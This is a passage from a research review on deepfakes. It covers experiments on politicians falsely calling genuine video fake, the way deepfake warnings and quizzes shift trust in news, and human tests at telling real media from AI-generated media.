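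Rini's theory offers one reason why video might hold up better. People use recordings to check testimony, whereas a written report is itself testimony, which readers who distrust journalists can easily reject. But some of the gap between text and video may come from the politician's replies, which also differed. The politician only had to say that a written story was untrue, but had to say that someone had faked the video, which is a more specific accusation and perhaps a less plausible one.

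Experiments with fabricated scandals have had mixed results on whether video is more powerful than text. In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (2025), Dan tested 2,085 people and found that fake videos damaged an innocent politician's reputation while text-only fakes did not. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) tested 443 people and found that homemade deepfakes could plant false memories but were not consistently more effective than simple text. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (2025), Barari, Lucas and Munger found deepfakes about as credible as the same misinformation in text or audio.

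Video may also keep influencing people after they stop believing it. In *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026), a deepfake affected even participants who believed a warning that it was fake. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a similar result among more than 3,000 American and Dutch adults, some of whom watched manipulated footage of politicians such as Nancy Pelosi. If genuine footage works the same way, a politician could convince viewers that a clip is fake and still not win back their support. Schiff and colleagues can't rule this out, because they asked their clearer question about belief only in their fifth study, which had no video.

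### Calling a video fake or apologizing for it

In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, a German team (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) later found a large effect with video. They argued that it was too early to conclude that falsely calling a real video a deepfake does not work. Half of the clips used by Schiff and colleagues had been somewhat familiar to participants, and people tend to find familiar information more believable. The team therefore chose American politicians whom Germans were unlikely to know.

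In an experiment in early 2024, participants watched genuine footage of a politician slurring their words. The politician was either Dade Phelan, the Republican speaker of the Texas House, or Robin Comey, a Democratic state representative in Connecticut. Participants had to imagine finding the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read an invented statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologized. The final sample was 182 people, mostly students, with an average age of 30.

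Both ratings in the table run from 1 to 7. On the second, 1 means "not technically manipulated", 4 means "undecided" and 7 means "technically manipulated".

| Politician | Reply | Leadership ability | Video manipulated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phelan | Deepfake claim | 4.39 | 5.21 |
| Phelan | Apology | 2.97 | 4.09 |
| Comey | Deepfake claim | 4.07 | 4.12 |
| Comey | Apology | 3.01 | 3.32 |

The gap in leadership ratings is about one standard deviation, roughly ten times the advantage of lying over apologizing that Schiff and colleagues found for written scandals. But an apology is a weak control because it confirms the accusation. A politician who admits to being drunk at work gives people a reason to doubt their ability. Grohmann and colleagues had no group in which the politician stayed silent, so their experiment can't show whether the lie raised ratings or the apology lowered them.

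The ratings of the video have the same problem, since someone who apologizes for a video is confirming that it is real. In the American studies, the uncertainty reply lowered belief in the scandal by 0.33 standard deviations compared with an apology, but by at most 0.15 compared with silence. This comparison is rough because the two studies worded the question differently. The claim also seemed to reduce trust in the media compared with an apology, perhaps because a politician who apologizes confirms that the journalists were right.

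Grohmann and colleagues also estimated that 0.20 points of the 1.22-point leadership gap, about a sixth, came from people thinking the video was manipulated. They measured this belief with a single question, which is imprecise, so the true share may be larger. Causation could also run the other way, if people who already thought well of the politician were more willing to accept the excuse. Still, the remaining five sixths is consistent with the apology itself causing much of the damage.

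People who read Phelan's supposed apology, in which he accepted that the video was real, were still undecided on average about whether it had been manipulated. Slurred speech may look like tampering. The survey also defined deepfakes just before the question, which could have made people suspicious.

Grohmann and colleagues point out that apologizing used to be the usual response to video evidence, because denying it was hardly feasible. Their results suggest that a politician caught on camera can do better by lying than by apologizing, at least with strangers who have no stake in the matter. The results don't show that calling the video fake works better than keeping quiet or issuing a plain denial.

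### A false fact-check of a genuine speech

People other than the accused can also call a video fake. In *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!* (2023), Hameleers and Marquart showed 788 Dutch adults a genuine video of Frans Timmermans, then a senior European Commission politician, promoting the EU's Green Deal on climate. Some participants then read an invented fact-check, which said either that the video contained inaccurate claims or that it was a deepfake. The deepfake version added, "The climate lobby manipulated this video to hide the truth about climate change."

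Both versions made the video less credible, and the deepfake accusation reduced its credibility no more than the accusation of ordinary error did. In a pretest, 108 people rated the video's credibility at 4.37 out of 7 with no fact-check, 3.84 after the claim of inaccuracy and 3.78 after the deepfake claim. Participants also found the deepfake accusation less believable than the milder one. As in the American comparison with plain denial, alleging fabrication had no clear advantage over saying that something was false.

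The researchers questioned everyone again three days later. Participants who had read either fact-check on the first day still found the video less credible than the control group did. Others read a fact-check only at this point, and they rated the video's credibility even lower than the first groups had on day one. Credibility had also fallen in the control group, which saw no accusation, so this doesn't show that delaying an accusation makes it more effective.

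In the main study, three groups had not yet read a fact-check on the first day, so their credibility ratings should have been about the same, but two of them differed significantly. The milder accusation lowered credibility compared with all three groups. Hameleers and Marquart report that the deepfake accusation lowered it significantly compared with only two, so the effect of that accusation is less certain.

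The false fact-checks did not change support for the Green Deal. This result may not apply to politicians facing scandals, because opinions on climate policy may be more settled than opinions of an unfamiliar politician, and Timmermans was not accused of anything. The experiment shows that a false label can weaken belief in a genuine video, but it didn't test whether a guilty person benefits from one.

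The researchers had expected the accusation to work best on people who did not consider climate change urgent, since it would suit their views. But on the first day, the accusation had more effect on people who considered climate change urgent. Those who disagreed with Timmermans may already have discounted the video, so the accusation could do less to change their opinion of it.

### What newer research has and hasn't tested

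The German experiment, which used data from early 2024, appears to be the latest published test of a politician falsely calling a genuine video a deepfake. Convincing AI video has since become much cheaper and easier to make. In 2024 Schiff and colleagues warned that false deepfake claims might become more effective as awareness of deepfakes grew. Nobody seems to have published a test of this with people used to current video generators.

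In some recent studies, people judged real and fake political media without a politician disputing any of it. Barari and colleagues asked participants to tell authentic videos from deepfakes, and participants often mistook authentic videos for fakes when the footage showed a politician from their own party in a scandal. Loyal voters may therefore dismiss genuine evidence even when the politician hasn't called it fake. *Detecting Synthetic, Doubting Authentic* had 1,800 participants judge real and AI-generated political images drawn from social media.

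*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) looks at real reactions outside the United States. It compares comments on posts about the war in Sudan that showed confirmed deepfakes, footage that people took for a deepfake, or authentic footage. The researchers collected the 80 to 100 most-liked comments on each post. After they dropped some posts, only one remained in the "perceived deepfake" group and one in the authentic group, so they can't separate the effect of a deepfake claim from other differences between the posts, such as who appeared in the footage.

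### Limits of the experiments

Participants saw each politician's reply only once, almost immediately after the scandal. Outside a survey, a denial may come days later, after people have formed an opinion. Politicians can repeat it, and journalists can answer it. In the second American study, a fact-check confirming the scandal removed the politician's gain. Repetition could help a liar by making the excuse familiar, or it could backfire if the liar claims "deepfake" too often. Grohmann and colleagues raise the second possibility, but none of these studies tested it.

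The experiments also measured what people said rather than what they did. Someone who ticks "agree" beside "I would vote for the politician" gives up nothing, particularly if the politician has retired or works in another country. In the American studies, people were least willing to support the politician by donating, and including this item in the index made the overall gain smaller.

The researchers chose retired politicians to avoid influencing real elections, but this makes the results harder to apply to current leaders. Voters know more about a sitting president and may have stronger loyalties, so a denial could rally more people or change fewer minds. The accusations were also fairly mild. Voters who would overlook an offensive remark or a drunken speech might react differently to footage of a bribe or a killing.

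Comparing a denial with silence also can't show how much people already distrust recordings. In the earlier bribery example, the video left a doubtful viewer 92% sure of the mayor's guilt if they thought fabrication very rare, but only 53% sure if they thought it more common. If a denial lowered the viewer's confidence from 92% to 53%, an experiment would detect the change. But a viewer who already thought fabrication more common would be 53% sure with or without the denial. The experiment would then show no benefit from the denial, even though the mayor would be just as well off as if it had worked.

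## What seeing or hearing about synthetic media does to trust: experiments

Other experiments leave out the politician's denial of a particular recording and test whether people start to doubt material that nobody has challenged. Some researchers show participants a fake, some reveal that a clip they have just watched or heard was fake, and some only warn that fakes exist. Participants learn something different in each case. Someone completely fooled by a fake learns nothing about fakes and so has no new reason to doubt genuine footage, but a warning can create doubt in someone who has never seen a deepfake.

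### Seeing a fake

Few researchers have measured how seeing a fake affects belief in genuine material. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a critical review, lists eight studies in which deepfakes measurably affected people's beliefs, and only two of them dealt with beliefs about authentic information.

One of those two was a British experiment from 2020 with 2,005 participants. It used a well-known deepfake in which Barack Obama seems to insult Donald Trump, until a split screen shows that the comedian Jordan Peele is the real speaker. Some participants saw the whole video, and others saw a clip of 4 or 26 seconds that ended before Peele appeared. The researchers asked whether Obama had ever called Trump by that insult. Between 15% and 17% of each group said yes, so the clips fooled no more people than the full video. But 35% to 37% of those who saw a clip said they didn't know, compared with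 about 28% of those who saw the full video.

People who answered "don't know" also trusted news on social media less, by 0.175 points on a four-point scale. The researchers concluded that deepfakes that deceive no one may still harm trust by making people uncertain. But the effect was tiny, since uncertainty rose by 8.5 percentage points, and multiplying that by 0.175 gives a fall in trust of 0.015 points. The clips had no other detectable effect on trust.

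Two features of the design weaken the conclusion further. The researchers assigned the clips at random but couldn't control who felt uncertain, so some other trait may have made the same people both unsure and distrustful. Every group also saw a deepfake, so the clips may have lowered trust slightly, or the full video, which explained the deepfake, may have raised it.

In *Seeing Is Not Believing*, Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) ran a study with 100 participants. One group first watched videos that were clearly disclosed as AI-generated, while a control group watched videos made by people. Both groups then watched videos made by people. The group that had started with AI videos reported more doubt about whether the later ones were authentic, less confidence in their own judgement and a weaker sense of social connection.

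Some of that doubt was reasonable, because a viewer who has just seen a run of AI videos has good grounds to expect that the next one will be AI-generated. The doubt would be excessive if it lasted after the viewer had seen plenty of genuine clips, or if it spread to places where AI videos are rare. The second part of the study also contained no fakes, so it can't show whether viewers became more suspicious of all videos or worse at telling real ones from fakes.

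Disclosure probably mattered a good deal. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a news agency's photograph or a matching AI image, which was labeled for some participants. Demand for the outlet's newsletter changed little on average, and participants were poor at recalling where the picture had come from. People who don't realize that an image is synthetic have little reason to think worse of the outlet, or of images in general.

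### Learning that one was fooled

In *After Deception*, Weikmann, Greber and Nikolaou (2025) gave 951 people in Germany one news item each, either authentic or a deepfake, as audio, ordinary video or 360-degree video. They then measured how credible participants found media of this kind, both before and after revealing whether the item was real.

Credibility fell among participants who had received a deepfake and stayed the same among those who had received something authentic, so answering the question twice doesn't explain the fall. People's confidence that they could tell real media from fake also fell, even among participants who had received only authentic material, so a person can evidently start to doubt their own judgement without thinking less of the media.

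Weikmann and colleagues found much the same result for all three formats. There was little sign that discovering a fake video does more damage than discovering fake audio, even though the special place Rini gives to video might suggest that it would.

The British experiment seems to show the opposite, because the participants who saw the video reveal Peele were less uncertain than the others. But the video revealed the trick within about a minute, before anyone had asked them what they believed, whereas the German participants had already judged the item when the researchers told them it was fake. Learning that they had misjudged it may have mattered more than learning that it was fake. It's also possible that the German participants had become wary of the researchers, who had just deceived them, and that a correction from a friend or a newspaper would have had less effect.

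### A warning placed above a video

*The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) reports two online experiments run with Americans in 2020. In the first, 1,396 people watched a fictional politician propose requiring doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw an actor's real performance and half saw a deepfake of it. A random half of each group also saw a warning above the video that computers can now convincingly make people appear to say things they never said. The warning didn't say that this particular video was fake.

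In the second experiment, 1,925 people who knew that Mitt Romney was a Republican watched a genuine clip from 2002 in which he promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. This is an unusual position for a Republican, so a viewer might reasonably suspect that the clip was fake. Again, half of the participants saw the warning.

Participants then rated how much they agreed that the video was a deepfake, on a seven-point scale. For the fictional politician, the warning raised agreement by 0.5 points (about 0.3 standard deviations) when the video was a deepfake and by 0.73 points (about 0.5 standard deviations) when it was real. For the Romney clip, it raised agreement by 0.26 points (about 0.2 standard deviations). The table gives the answers behind two of these effects.

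| Video | Warning | Said it wasn't a deepfake | Neither | Said it was a deepfake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake of the fictional politician | No | 44% | 32% | 24% |
| Deepfake of the fictional politician | Yes | 26% | 39% | 35% |
| Genuine Romney clip | No | 30% | 46% | 24% |
| Genuine Romney clip | Yes | 25% | 41% | 35% |

The warning made about one viewer in ten switch to calling the genuine Romney clip a deepfake, and nearly as many switched for the actual deepfake. Participants could not tell the fictional politician's real video from the fake one, with or without the warning. In signal detection terms, their discernment was close to zero throughout, and the warning increased only their bias towards answering "fake".

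The warning also changed what people thought they knew about Romney. Later in the survey, participants who had seen it were 14 percentage points less likely to answer correctly that he had at some point supported women's access to abortion. When asked to name any three facts about him, they were 3 points less likely to describe him as pro-choice. So the warning led some participants to discard true information that the video contained.

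The size of these effects probably depends partly on where the warning appeared. People usually assume that a notice is there for a reason, so a participant who sees a deepfake warning directly above a video may infer that the video is suspect. Ternovski and colleagues point out that politicians could exploit this just by saying, truthfully, that deepfakes exist. But the experiments don't show how someone would react to a video of a senator a few days after reading an article about deepfakes.

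Other researchers have found that a general warning doesn't always have this effect. In the three experiments of *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, participants watched a deepfake of someone apparently admitting guilt. Warning them that this video was a deepfake made them more likely to believe that it was, but a general warning that deepfakes exist had no effect on that belief. People may already have known this by the time of these experiments, though the videos and the wording also differed from those used in 2020.

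Yet the general warning still made participants think the person was less guilty. People can apparently give a video less weight without deciding that it is fake. If they treat genuine videos the same way, researchers who ask only "Is this a deepfake?" will miss part of the loss of trust. In these experiments the confession was fabricated, so the warning brought people closer to the truth.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* also used a fake video, supposedly from a witness who was described as either highly credible or not. A warning made the video seem less reliable in both cases, but more so when the witness was described as credible. If this also holds for genuine footage, warnings would reduce belief most in footage from credible sources.

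### Warnings that come before other news

In their Canadian experiment, Tulin and colleagues gave the warning separately from the items that people judged. One group watched an explainer, about two minutes long, on making a fake news article and a realistic image of Vladimir Putin's conviction for war crimes. Another watched one of similar length on making a poem and a picture about a car built from potatoes, and a control group watched nothing. Everyone then saw eight headlines with pictures, four genuine and four AI-generated, and said whether each event had ever happened.

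The disinformation video raised the odds of calling an item fake by a factor of 1.16 compared with the control group. Someone who would otherwise call half of the items fake would call about 54% of them fake after watching it. The increase was about the same for genuine and fabricated news.

However, Tulin and colleagues calculated d' and c for each participant and found no significant difference between the three groups in either measure. Average c, with its sign converted so that positive values indicate a bias towards "fake", was 0.07 in the control group, 0.19 after the art video and 0.22 after the disinformation video. The averages rise in the expected order, but if the videos had no effect, differences at least this large would still occur about 12% of the time.

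The two analyses give different results partly because they treat the data differently. Each participant judged only four genuine items and four fakes, so an individual's d' and c are very rough. The odds calculation pooled more than 7,100 answers, which gives it more power, but it treated them as independent even though each participant gave eight. That can make a result look more certain than it is. The experiment is therefore moderate evidence that an explainer makes people more suspicious, and it provides no evidence that an explainer makes them more discerning.

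It's also uncertain which part of the disinformation video caused the effect. The art video did not significantly increase "fake" answers compared with no video, but its effect didn't differ significantly from the disinformation video's either (p = 0.66). Perhaps seeing what the tools can do is enough to make people answer "fake" more often. Many people who watched the disinformation video wrote afterwards that it scared them and that they no longer knew what to believe, while most who watched the art video said it had prompted no particular thoughts.

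*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) studied warnings about misinformation in general. In late 2022, 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong viewed posts on an imitation Facebook page. The posts contained fact-checks, tips on judging news, or news coverage of misinformation. Each came in a standard version and a version the researchers had redesigned to try to avoid side effects. For instance, the redesigned coverage explained that most people rarely encounter misinformation. Participants then rated the accuracy of true and false claims.

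In the United States, five of the six versions reduced belief in false claims, and four reduced belief in true ones, by between 0.10 and 0.13 points on the rating scale. In Poland, four reduced belief in true claims, by between 0.13 and 0.16 points. The redesigned versions did no better than the standard ones. Standard tips for spotting fake news didn't significantly reduce belief in true claims in either country, and nothing had a significant effect in Hong Kong.

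The standard American fact-check lowered ratings of false claims by 0.35 points and ratings of true claims by 0.11. If a one-point drop is as harmful for a true claim as it is helpful for a false one, the fact-check does more good than harm only when more than about 23% of the claims a person sees are false. When 5% are false, the harm is almost six times the benefit. This calculation assumes that the extra scepticism spreads to every true claim a person sees, which is probably too pessimistic.

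Hoes and colleagues surveyed the Americans again a week later and found that all the effects had disappeared, including the reduction in belief in false claims. Most of the posts had never affected trust in journalists, scientists or other institutions.

### A newspaper that warned its own readers

People who trust the news less might stop reading it, or they might rely more on the source they trust most. Campante, Durante and colleagues tested these possibilities with the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a respected German daily, in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (2026). The newspaper invited readers to take a quiz in February and March 2025. Of the 17,199 who took it, 94% were subscribers.

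About half of the readers saw three pairs of pictures and had to identify the ones AI had generated. The others saw three pairs of real pictures and had to say where each photo was taken. Readers answered 88% of the questions about places correctly but only 28% of the questions about AI. Each AI question had four possible answers (left, right, both or neither), so their score was barely above the 25% expected from random guessing.

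Afterwards, readers who had taken the AI quiz were 0.31 standard deviations more concerned about misinformation. They also trusted every outlet and platform slightly less, including the Süddeutsche Zeitung, public television, the tabloid Bild, Instagram, TikTok and X. Trust in the Süddeutsche Zeitung fell by only 0.02 points on a scale from 0 to 3, on which the control group averaged 2.91.

Campante and colleagues found a small loss of trust, which they put at 0.1 standard deviations in their 2025 working paper and about 0.05 in their slides from July 2026. The figures may be compatible. In the slides, trust fell by 0.05 to 0.07 standard deviations for most single outlets, and by about 0.09 on an index that averages the ratings of all the outlets (0.037 points against a standard deviation of 0.397). Averaging cancels out some of the random variation between people, so the same drop in points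 comes to more standard deviations.

The quiz may have exaggerated the danger, because up to half of its pictures were AI-generated, a far higher share than readers will find in a careful newspaper. Readers did learn how badly they recognise AI images, but this alone was not a good reason to trust the Süddeutsche Zeitung less, since they rely on its editors to check its pictures.

The researchers could follow about 6,000 of these readers on the newspaper's website. Over the next three days, those who had taken the AI quiz made 2.5% more daily visits than the control group, or roughly one extra visit per person every nine days. The difference then shrank and was no longer statistically significant after the fifth day. Over five months, roughly 2.9% of the quiz group cancelled their subscriptions, compared with about 4.1% of the control group. That is about a third fewer cancellations, but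 only about 12 more subscribers kept per 1,000.

The extra visits came from people who already read the newspaper a lot, who made about 0.26 more visits a day. Light readers' visits did not change, although both groups became equally concerned about misinformation. Before the experiment, Campante and colleagues recorded a plan to compare the two groups, without predicting which would respond more (Campante 2025, *AI Misinformation and Trust in News*). The quiz seems to have strengthened an existing reading habit.

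The quiz's difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the extra visits, since control participants who found their own quiz hard behaved no differently from those who found it easy. The results were also similar when the researchers used readers who had taken neither quiz as the comparison group. Curiosity about AI doesn't explain the extra visits either, because the harder quiz didn't lead people to read more articles about the subject.

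The difference in visits faded within days, but the difference in subscriptions grew from 0.4 percentage points after two months to 1.2 after five. A brief burst of concern could explain the first difference, but it isn't obvious what caused the second. Readers who had taken the AI quiz also didn't say they would pay more for a subscription, even though more of them kept one.

In February 2026 the researchers surveyed a different sample of 1,683 people to look for longer-run effects. The AI quiz had no detectable effect on concern about misinformation or on trust in any outlet. The estimate for concern is precise enough to rule out an increase close to the original 0.31 standard deviations. The results for trust are much less conclusive, because the survey was too small to reliably detect a fall of 0.05 standard deviations. Trust in the Süddeutsche Zeitung was also near the top of the scale,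 averaging 2.997 out of 3.

### How demand can rise while trust falls

Campante and colleagues explain their results with a simple model. Readers want to know what is true, and each outlet gives them a noisy signal of it. The noisier the signal, measured by its variance, the less readers want the outlet. Fakes raise the variance of an ordinary outlet's signal by Δ. A trustworthy outlet can keep some of this noise out by checking what it publishes, so its variance rises only by αΔ, where α lies between 0 and 1. An α of 1 means checking keeps out none of the noise.

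Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader relies on a newspaper whose signal has a variance of 1 and a social media feed whose signal has a variance of 2. The standard way to combine two independent noisy signals is to weight each by the inverse of its variance, so the newspaper gets two thirds of the weight. Fakes then add 3 to the feed's variance.

| Situation | Newspaper's variance | Feed's variance | Weight on the newspaper |
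|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fakes | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| Newspaper keeps out none of the added noise (α = 1) | 4 | 5 | 56% |
| Newspaper keeps out 80% of it (α = 0.2) | 1.6 | 5 | 76% |

In the last row, the newspaper is less reliable than it was before the fakes, so the reader is right to trust it less. But the feed has become much worse, so the reader should also rely on the newspaper more.

An outlet can be more reliable than its competitors and still not gain reliance. In the middle row, the newspaper is still better than the feed but has lost much of its advantage. With this weighting rule, reliance on the newspaper increases only if α is smaller than the newspaper's original variance divided by the feed's, which is 0.5 here. An outlet that started out very accurate therefore has to keep out nearly all the new noise, because it has more accuracy to lose. Campante and colleagues extend their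 model by letting outlets pay to lower α, and find that better outlets generally spend more on this and can then charge higher prices.

The model fits the German results, but so would the simpler explanation that a newspaper advertises its own competence when it gives readers a clever quiz about fakes. The Süddeutsche Zeitung has also used the slogan "The truth cannot be generated. Only investigated." A similar quiz from an unknown website might have lowered trust in newspapers without leading anyone to visit them. The model also assumes that readers know which outlets check their material. Nearly all the participants already paid for the newspaper and gave it almost the highest possible trust rating, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who trust no outlet.

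This result shows why lower trust in a survey doesn't necessarily mean that people will abandon the news. It also gives newspapers a commercial reason to issue warnings. Campante and colleagues estimate that the extra retention would be worth €456,000 a year to the Süddeutsche Zeitung, while the small loss of trust also affects its competitors.

### Whether warnings do more than fakes

None of these experiments randomly assigned people to see an undisclosed fake, a fake that was then revealed, or a warning, and then tested them all on the same genuine items. Comparing separate experiments suggests that knowing about fakes creates more doubt than seeing them. In Britain, a deepfake shown without explanation barely changed trust in news, and Adena and colleagues found that AI images had little effect on demand for an outlet. By contrast, Ternovski and colleagues found that a warning of a few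 lines, without any fake, made people noticeably more likely to reject a genuine video.

That comparison favours warnings, however, because the studies measured different outcomes. Ternovski and colleagues asked about a single video directly below their warning, and the effect on genuine footage was 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations. When the warning came before unrelated items, as in Canada, the effect was a few percentage points. Trust in whole outlets fell by 0.1 standard deviations or less in Germany, and Hoes and colleagues mostly found no change in trust. Warnings seem to reduce trust mainly in whatever people judge next, with little effect on their general opinion of the media.

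When researchers followed up later, the changes in attitude had usually disappeared. But each experiment gave people only one warning, and people see such warnings repeatedly in the news. When Ternovski and colleagues searched five popular American news sites in March 2021, they found 11,700 articles on deepfakes, 62.5% of which used words such as "threat" or "danger". An effect that lasts less than a week could still matter if a new headline renews it every few days. The control groups had also read such headlines for years, so comparing against them measures only the effect of one more warning.

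Fakes and warnings are also harder to separate outside a laboratory. A convincing deepfake of a politician leads to news reports, fact-checks and platform labels, which reach many people who never saw the fake. Some of the harm that experiments attribute to warnings is therefore an indirect effect of fakes. Cutting back on warnings would not remove all of that harm, and would leave more people open to deception.

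A warning that also teaches people what to look for might avoid some of the damage. In September 2025, Campante and colleagues began a second, much larger experiment, registered as *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), with about 150,000 Süddeutsche Zeitung subscribers. One group received an article and quiz on how to recognise deepfake videos, another received an unrelated article, and a third received nothing. The registered outcomes are visits and subscriptions, so the experiment can test whether such lessons increase demand for a newspaper, but not whether they change how willing its readers are to believe genuine videos.

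## How often people take genuine material for fake: detection tests and surveys

Detection tests show how often people reject genuine material, whereas the experiments on exposure measured how far a fake or a warning shifts belief. Researchers mix genuine items with AI-generated ones, ask people to sort them, and count the mistakes. A single accuracy score can hide how often people reject genuine items, because it combines those mistakes with mistakes about fakes.

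### Accuracy on real and generated items

Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 36 silent clips of films, historical scenes and nature. Half of the clips were real, though participants didn't know the proportion. They mistook 36% of the real clips for AI-generated ones and recognised 57% of the generated clips. They recognised fewest of the clips that Google's Veo 3 had made from a written description (43%) and most of those that began as a still picture (79%).

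Participants recognised only 48% of the real nature footage as real. Across all clips, though, they answered "AI" about 47% of the time, slightly less than the share that were AI-generated. These totals don't support Sarfraz and colleagues' conclusion that people had a general bias toward assuming that clips were synthetic. The nature clips fit that conclusion better, but the study used only 18 real clips across all three themes, so a few odd-looking landscapes could explain the low score.

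In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) deliberately made the task hard by running each description through the image generator Midjourney several times and keeping the most realistic portraits. The 165 participants correctly classified 56% of the real portraits and 52% of the generated ones, or 54% overall. They therefore took 44% of the real portraits for fake, although Pavão hadn't picked those to look artificial. Convincing fakes are enough to produce this result, because viewers who can't tell the two kinds apart have to guess, and if they guess evenly they will reject half of the genuine pictures.

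People accepted many more real images as genuine in a larger test by Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*. The 192 participants judged either everyday scenes or mostly newsworthy subjects such as war, disasters and politics. Some images were original files, while others had been shared several times on platforms such as WhatsApp and X, or were scans or photographs of a printout or screen. Both groups correctly identified about 80% of the real images, but only 58% of the generated everyday scenes and 40% of the generated news scenes were identified as generated.

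In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked 20 reviewers to judge whether videos of wars, disasters and other emergencies were real or generated, with "uncertain" as a third option. For real videos, 72% of the judgments were "real", 23% "generated" and 5% "uncertain".

The table adds rough figures for discernment (d') and response bias (c), calculated from each study's overall percentages. The figures for the crisis videos leave out the "uncertain" answers.

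| Study | Material | Genuine items recognised | Fakes recognised | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Everyday images | 80% | 58% | 1.05 | −0.32 |
| Li and colleagues | News images | 79% | 40% | 0.56 | −0.54 |
| Liang and colleagues | Crisis videos | 72% | 60% | 1.06 | −0.17 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Film, history and nature clips | 64% | 57% | 0.53 | −0.09 |
| Pavão | Portraits | 56% | 52% | 0.19 | −0.05 |

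In every row c is negative, so people leaned at least slightly towards "genuine". They still rejected between a fifth and almost half of the genuine items, mainly because they couldn't tell them from fakes. The table can't show whether people are becoming more suspicious over time, because the studies used different material and different generators.

### What people say they do when unsure

At the end of their test, Li and colleagues asked participants which answer they leaned towards when they couldn't decide. In the everyday group, 70% said "AI-generated", and in the news group 89% did. The researchers call this a "crisis of trust" and warn that people may be unduly sceptical of genuine news.

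The same participants behaved quite differently in the test. The news group answered "AI" only about 30% of the time, although half of the images were AI-generated. Participants often felt unsure, so a lack of doubt does not explain the difference. For images that the researchers had scanned or photographed again, participants felt somewhat or very certain about only 23% of their answers. If they had answered "AI" in even two thirds of the remaining cases, more than half of their answers would have been "AI", but only about a third were.

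Some participants who chose "ambiguous" on the confidence scale may still have had a preference, so the rule they described, "assume it's AI", might apply to only a few images. They also answered the question after a long test full of fakes, when that rule may have seemed prudent. Their answers are therefore weak evidence about how people judge pictures, though they may reveal something about how people would like to handle doubt. If a politician's denial leaves a viewer undecided, a tendency to assume the picture is fake would help the politician, but Li and colleagues didn't test that situation.

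People can also come to expect fakes after someone else is fooled by one. A social media user interviewed for *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) described struggling to correct a parent who had shared fabricated footage, and increasingly assumed that content was synthetic. Two other interviewees worried that suspicion could weaken people's response to real events. The interviews included only four viewers and two content creators, so they can't show how common these attitudes are.

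### How the test affects the answers

Researchers tell participants in a detection test that some of the material is fake, and in most tests half of it is. Participants who expect that proportion have good reason to reject anything that looks a little odd, even if they would accept it in an ordinary social media feed.

Participants in *Synthetic Realities* rejected 36% of the real clips, but that rate depends on the setting and is not an estimate of how many real clips people reject while scrolling. If viewers applied the same standard to 1,000 clips of which 950 were genuine, they would reject about 342 genuine clips and catch about 28 of the 50 fakes. They would be right about 64% of the time, whereas someone who accepted every clip would be right 95% of the time.

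However, it is hard to predict how the share of fakes in a test affects people's answers. In the crisis video benchmark, about 90% of the videos were AI-generated. Reviewers who knew or noticed this should have leaned heavily towards "generated", but the reviewers gave that answer only about 56% of the time. Perhaps they assumed a more even mix, or perhaps the truth default still applied. None of the studies in the table varied only the share of fakes, so they can't show how much of the suspicion comes from the test.

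Being asked to look for AI also changes how people watch. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, tracked the eyes of 40 people as they watched 20 five-second videos and described what happened in each, then watched another 20 and said whether each was AI-generated. When participants watched AI-generated videos, their eyes rested on each spot more briefly and made longer jumps across the screen if they were checking for AI than if they were describing the scene. In one video, people describing it watched a balloon burst, while those checking for AI paid more attention to a rotating stick that had turned into two.

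All participants did the two tasks in the same order, so practice or tiredness may explain some of the difference. They answered correctly about 66% of the time. According to the percentages in the text, they mistook roughly 31% of the real videos for AI-generated ones and 36% of the generated videos for real ones, but a caption in the paper describes real videos as the more common source of error.

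### Doubting true news

Far more research has tested whether people believe true news. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 67 articles reporting experiments with 194,438 participants from 40 countries. In nearly all of these experiments, people rated the accuracy of real headlines or stories, some true and some that fact-checkers had found false. This is a different task from a detection test, because a true story can carry an AI-generated picture and a genuine photograph can illustrate a false story.

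Overall, people were good at telling true news from false, rating true news as more accurate by 1.12 standard deviations. But they were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true, by 0.32 standard deviations. Before any weighting for sample size, true items averaged 0.60 on a scale from 0 (inaccurate) to 1 (accurate), which is 0.40 short of a perfect rating. False items averaged 0.36, where a perfect rating would be 0.

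Of the roughly 42,000 participants whose individual answers were available, about 59% leaned towards scepticism and 35% towards belief. The lean towards scepticism was stronger for headlines with a picture than for plain text.

Participants' scepticism also depended on politics. They showed no clear lean towards belief or disbelief when news suited their own side, but leaned towards disbelief by about 0.58 standard deviations when it suited the other side. They were about equally good at telling true items from false ones in both cases. This fits the comments on the Pretti video, where people seemed to reject footage that complicated a story they cared about.

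How researchers choose the headlines may explain much of the overall result. Fact-checkers tend to examine claims that already look dubious, so false headlines taken from them may be unusually easy to reject. Three of the papers instead collected headlines automatically as news outlets published them. Their 10,170 participants, all in the United States, were worse at telling true from false and leaned towards believing too much. Pavão's hand-picked portraits raise the opposite concern, since harder fakes lead people to reject more genuine pictures. Neither kind of test can give a general rate of disbelief in genuine material, because the rate depends on the false items shown with it.

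People see far more true news than false news, so Pfänder and Altay conclude that rejecting true news could distort people's beliefs more than accepting false news, even if they made both mistakes at the same rate.

### Detectors and chatbots that flag genuine material

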